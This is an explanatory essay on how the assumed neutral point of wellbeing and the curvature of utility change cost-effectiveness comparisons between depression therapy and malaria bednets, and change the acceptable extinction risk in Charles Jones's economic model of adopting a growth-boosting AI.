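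Only a few surveys have asked people directly how low their satisfaction would have to be for them to prefer death to life. A British survey of 75 people put this point at about 2, and a survey of 70 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya put it at 0.56. Preliminary results from 600 people in the United States, Brazil and China put it at 25 on a scale of 100. With the 2022 figures, using the Ghana and Kenya result makes bednets slightly better than therapy, while using the British result makes therapy better. People may want to go on living for their children's sake or because dying frightens them, so the point at which they would choose death could be lower than the point at which life stops being good for them.

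Health economists face the same problem. When they calculate quality-adjusted life years, they can give health states worse than death a negative quality score. In one group of elderly Swedes, 1.8 percent had health conditions with negative scores, yet 45 percent of the people with those conditions said they were happy or fairly happy.

The neutral point can change a recommendation even when no policy saves lives. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) explains that British Treasury guidance uses the neutral point to convert the money value of a healthy year into a money value for wellbeing. Suppose a healthy year is worth $70,000 and healthy people rate their lives at 8. If the neutral point is 1, a healthy year is seven points above neutral, so each point is worth $10,000. If the neutral point is 3, the difference is five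 points, and each is worth $14,000. A mental health program that costs $12,000 per point is then worth its cost only if the neutral point is 3.

### What the two sides estimate now

In March 2023, GiveWell researcher Cohen replied with an estimate that therapy produces 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 and bednets 70, using deprivationism and a neutral point of 0.5. Most of the disagreement with the 2022 comparison was about evidence. Cohen multiplied the estimated benefit of therapy by 0.75 because programs often work less well on a large scale, by 0.8 because patients may tell interviewers what they want to hear, by 0.85 because disappointing studies often go unpublished, and by 0.8 because the benefits may fade sooner. Cohen then multiplied by 0.9 and 0.8 to allow for uncertainty in converting depression scores to life satisfaction. Together, these adjustments leave 29 percent of the original benefit.

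Cohen also reduced the estimated benefit to the patient's family. The Happier Lives Institute had assumed that every other member of the household gained 53 percent as much as the patient. One of the three studies behind that figure had in fact found that parents became more depressed. Correcting the mistake lowered the figure to 38 percent and the total for therapy from 77 to 62. Cohen's own guess was 15 percent.

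Plant and McGuire wrote in the Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) that clear evidence supported only about 5 percent of GiveWell's total reduction. They were sympathetic to some of the other discounts but thought GiveWell had set their sizes by intuition. Cohen had acknowledged that the adjustments were subjective and said that therapy might be anywhere from 5 to 80 percent as cost-effective as bednets.

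They also objected that GiveWell had used only its "house view" of death, one of the most favorable to saving lives. The objection is fair, but it matters less if GiveWell is right about therapy. If therapy is valued at 17 and bednets at their 2022 figures, a deprivationist should prefer therapy only if the neutral point is above about 4.3.

The Happier Lives Institute has since lowered its estimate of therapy's benefit from 10.5 WELLBYs per person treated in early 2023 to 1.8, which matches GiveWell's 2023 estimate. A new analysis in November 2024 put therapy at 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, and the Happier Lives Institute (2025) still used that figure in its recommendations a year later. Their estimates per $1,000 differ because GiveWell assumed a cost of $105 per person and the Happier Lives Institute now assumes $45.

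| Estimate | Therapy, WELLBYs per $1,000 | Bednets, WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Happier Lives Institute, 2022 | 77 | 6 to 89, depending on the neutral point |
| GiveWell, 2023 | 17 | 70, with a neutral point of 0.5 |
| Happier Lives Institute, 2025 | 40 | due for revision |

With therapy at 40 and the old figures for bednets, the neutral point at which the recommendation changes rises from 0.7 to about 2.9. All three surveys put the neutral point below that, so a deprivationist who trusts them should now choose bednets.

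Another of Cohen's objections is now weaker. The 2022 figures implied that treating 17 people for depression was worth as much as preventing one death from malaria, which Cohen thought implausible. At 1.8 WELLBYs per person and a neutral point of 0.5, the number is about 124 people.

The cost of therapy may reverse the recommendation again. StrongMinds spent about $23 per person in 2024. If the benefit is still 1.8 WELLBYs per person, therapy now produces 78 WELLBYs per $1,000, more than GiveWell's figure for bednets. But StrongMinds has handed treatment over to volunteers, teachers and partner organizations, and cheaper treatment might help people less. The Happier Lives Institute regards the lack of a relevant randomized trial as a core uncertainty, and StrongMinds is raising money for such a trial.

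The estimate for bednets could rise too. In 2025 Giving What We Can, which advises donors, put some of the Happier Lives Institute's more recent assumptions into the 2022 model. The estimated benefits of bednets to the living grew substantially, and the total came close to that of the recommended therapy charities. The Happier Lives Institute agreed that its analyses were inconsistent, but thought it too early to conclude that the benefits were so large, because nobody has good direct evidence of how preventing malaria affects wellbeing. If the benefits are that large, the neutral point and the badness of death will matter much less, because benefits to the living count even on an Epicurean view.

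In *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), Giving What We Can decided not to rely on the Happier Lives Institute yet and kept GiveWell as its only guide to global health charities. The Institute's *Research agenda for 2026* (2026) includes a new analysis of bednets. The Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2026) covers 24 charities but leaves out those that mainly save lives, because of the philosophical complications.

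### How fast extra money loses value

When a policy offers people more money in exchange for a risk to their lives, the result depends on both the zero point and *curvature*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Curvature works like the exponent *e* in income-based weights. Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter at a curvature of 2 and to an eighth at 3.

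The Stanford economist Charles Jones showed how much this can matter in a model of artificial intelligence. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked whether a society should use an AI that would greatly speed up economic growth but might kill everyone. The working paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the utility of a year of life as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

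Here c is consumption, γ is the curvature, and ū is a constant that fixes how good it is to be alive compared with being dead, which counts as zero. To set ū, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million for an American with about 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. If c is 1 today, Jones must choose ū so that u equals 6.

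| Consumption | Curvature 1 (logarithmic) | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 times as much | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 55 times as much | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.50 |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so substantial gains are always possible. At a curvature of 2, even unlimited wealth provides only a sixth more utility than life today.

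### How much risk to accept

Let U₀ be the total utility of the future without the AI, U₁ the total if people use it and survive, and δ the chance that it kills everyone. Extinction has a utility of zero, so using the AI is worth (1 − δ)U₁ on average. That is better than U₀ as long as δ is below

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁.

Adding a constant to the utility of every year of life would change the ratio, and therefore the answer this formula gives.

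Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without the AI and 10 percent with it, and gives each later year 2 percent less weight than the one before. At a curvature of 2, U₀ is 325 and U₁ is 341.7. U₀/U₁ is 0.951, so society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent.

| Curvature | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
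| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

These figures come from the working paper. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summarizes the published version as giving an acceptable risk of 33 percent under logarithmic utility and 2 percent or less at a curvature of 2 or 3. The two accounts give different figures for a curvature of 2, but in both the acceptable risk falls sharply as curvature rises. So two people who agreed about everything the AI would do could still disagree about whether to use it because one of them cared more about getting very rich.

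A simpler version of the model lets society choose how long to run the AI, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. Society should stop once a year of life is worth 10 times annual consumption, because the expected loss from a 1 percent risk of death then equals the gain from 10 percent growth. Under logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, after which people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. At a curvature of 2 it takes four and a half years, after which people are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent.

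If the risk is 2 percent a year, society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. A year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption, so the recommendation changes at a risk of about 1.7 percent a year. Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent figures for illustration, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to say whether it is above or below that threshold.

### If the technology also lengthens life

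An AI that could speed up growth so much might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones models this by cutting the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At a curvature of 3, the acceptable risk then rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

Extra years do not lose their value the way extra dollars do. Someone who has no use for a fourth television may still want to live another century. Jones describes longer life and the risk of extinction as "in the same units", because a person who dies of cancer and a person killed by an AI both lose the rest of their lives.

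The result depends on treating a 10 percent chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each individual faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and says this could justify more caution.

### The people who might be born later

One reason to think extinction is worse is that it also prevents all future generations from existing. Jones's model includes them but discounts the future at 2 percent a year, so the whole population alive a century from now gets about 14 percent of the weight of today's population, and the population five centuries from now gets almost none.

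If the AI offers only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk. Even if consumption became infinite, the acceptable risk would approach zero as discounting disappears, because society would be risking an endless future for a finite gain. If the AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk. In one of Jones's examples with very little discounting, society should accept a risk of about 91 percent, even when the curvature of utility is 3.

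That figure arises because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones replies that permanent growth is not essential. If the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's utility without discounting should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. This answers the objection about permanent growth, but it still assumes that a larger population is better in proportion to its size.

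In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) objects that an AI able to double lifespans would probably change birth rates too. The post replaces births and deaths with a single population growth rate, 1 percent without the AI and 2 percent with it, and tries several ways of valuing population size. The acceptable risk is 52 percent if value rises in proportion to population, 36 percent if it rises with the logarithm, and 8 percent with a more cautious formula.

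The 36 percent depends on a mistake about the zero point. harsimony sets the starting population to 1 to simplify the algebra, reasoning that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing. But the logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of eight billion is about 23, while extinction stays at zero in both cases. With a starting population of eight billion and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk is about 10 percent. The wider point still holds, because the model's answer depends heavily on how much good adding people does.

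Someone who gives future generations no weight can still have strong reasons to reduce the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and about how well spending on safety works. When only people alive today were counted, the best level of spending averaged 8 percent of national output, although it was zero in a third of the runs.

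### What a year of life is worth

The other main objection concerns the figure of six years' consumption for a year of life. It comes from estimates of the value of a statistical life, which vary a good deal and describe small risks to Americans today. At a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 4.9 to 2.6 percent if a year of life is worth 12 years' consumption, and rises to 8.7 percent if it is worth three. The choice of curvature matters more, since under logarithmic utility the acceptable risk stays between about 24 and 50 percent over the same range. harsimony gives 1.5 as a typical measured value for curvature, which would make the acceptable risk about 10 percent.

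The calibration also implies a neutral point in dollars. At a curvature of 2, utility reaches zero when consumption falls to a seventh of today's American average, or about $5,700 a year, and at a curvature of 3, when it falls to about $11,100. Jones puts consumption in the least developed countries at about a fiftieth of the American level, or $800. Taken literally, the formula implies that people there have lives worse than death, which is as hard to accept as a neutral point of 5 for Rwanda.

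Jones could point out that redrawing that part of the curve for poorer people would leave every result above unchanged, because the calculation starts from American living standards and consumption only rises from there. But whether to risk building an AI that might kill everyone is not a decision for Americans alone. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Jones's institute at Stanford, reports that people in poorer countries might accept more risk because extra money is worth more to them. At a curvature of 2, the formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10 percent for someone who consumes half the American average, twice the figure for the average American. Jones also suggests that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than most people. If so, the people who decide how much risk to run would be using a different curve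 from the people who have to share it.
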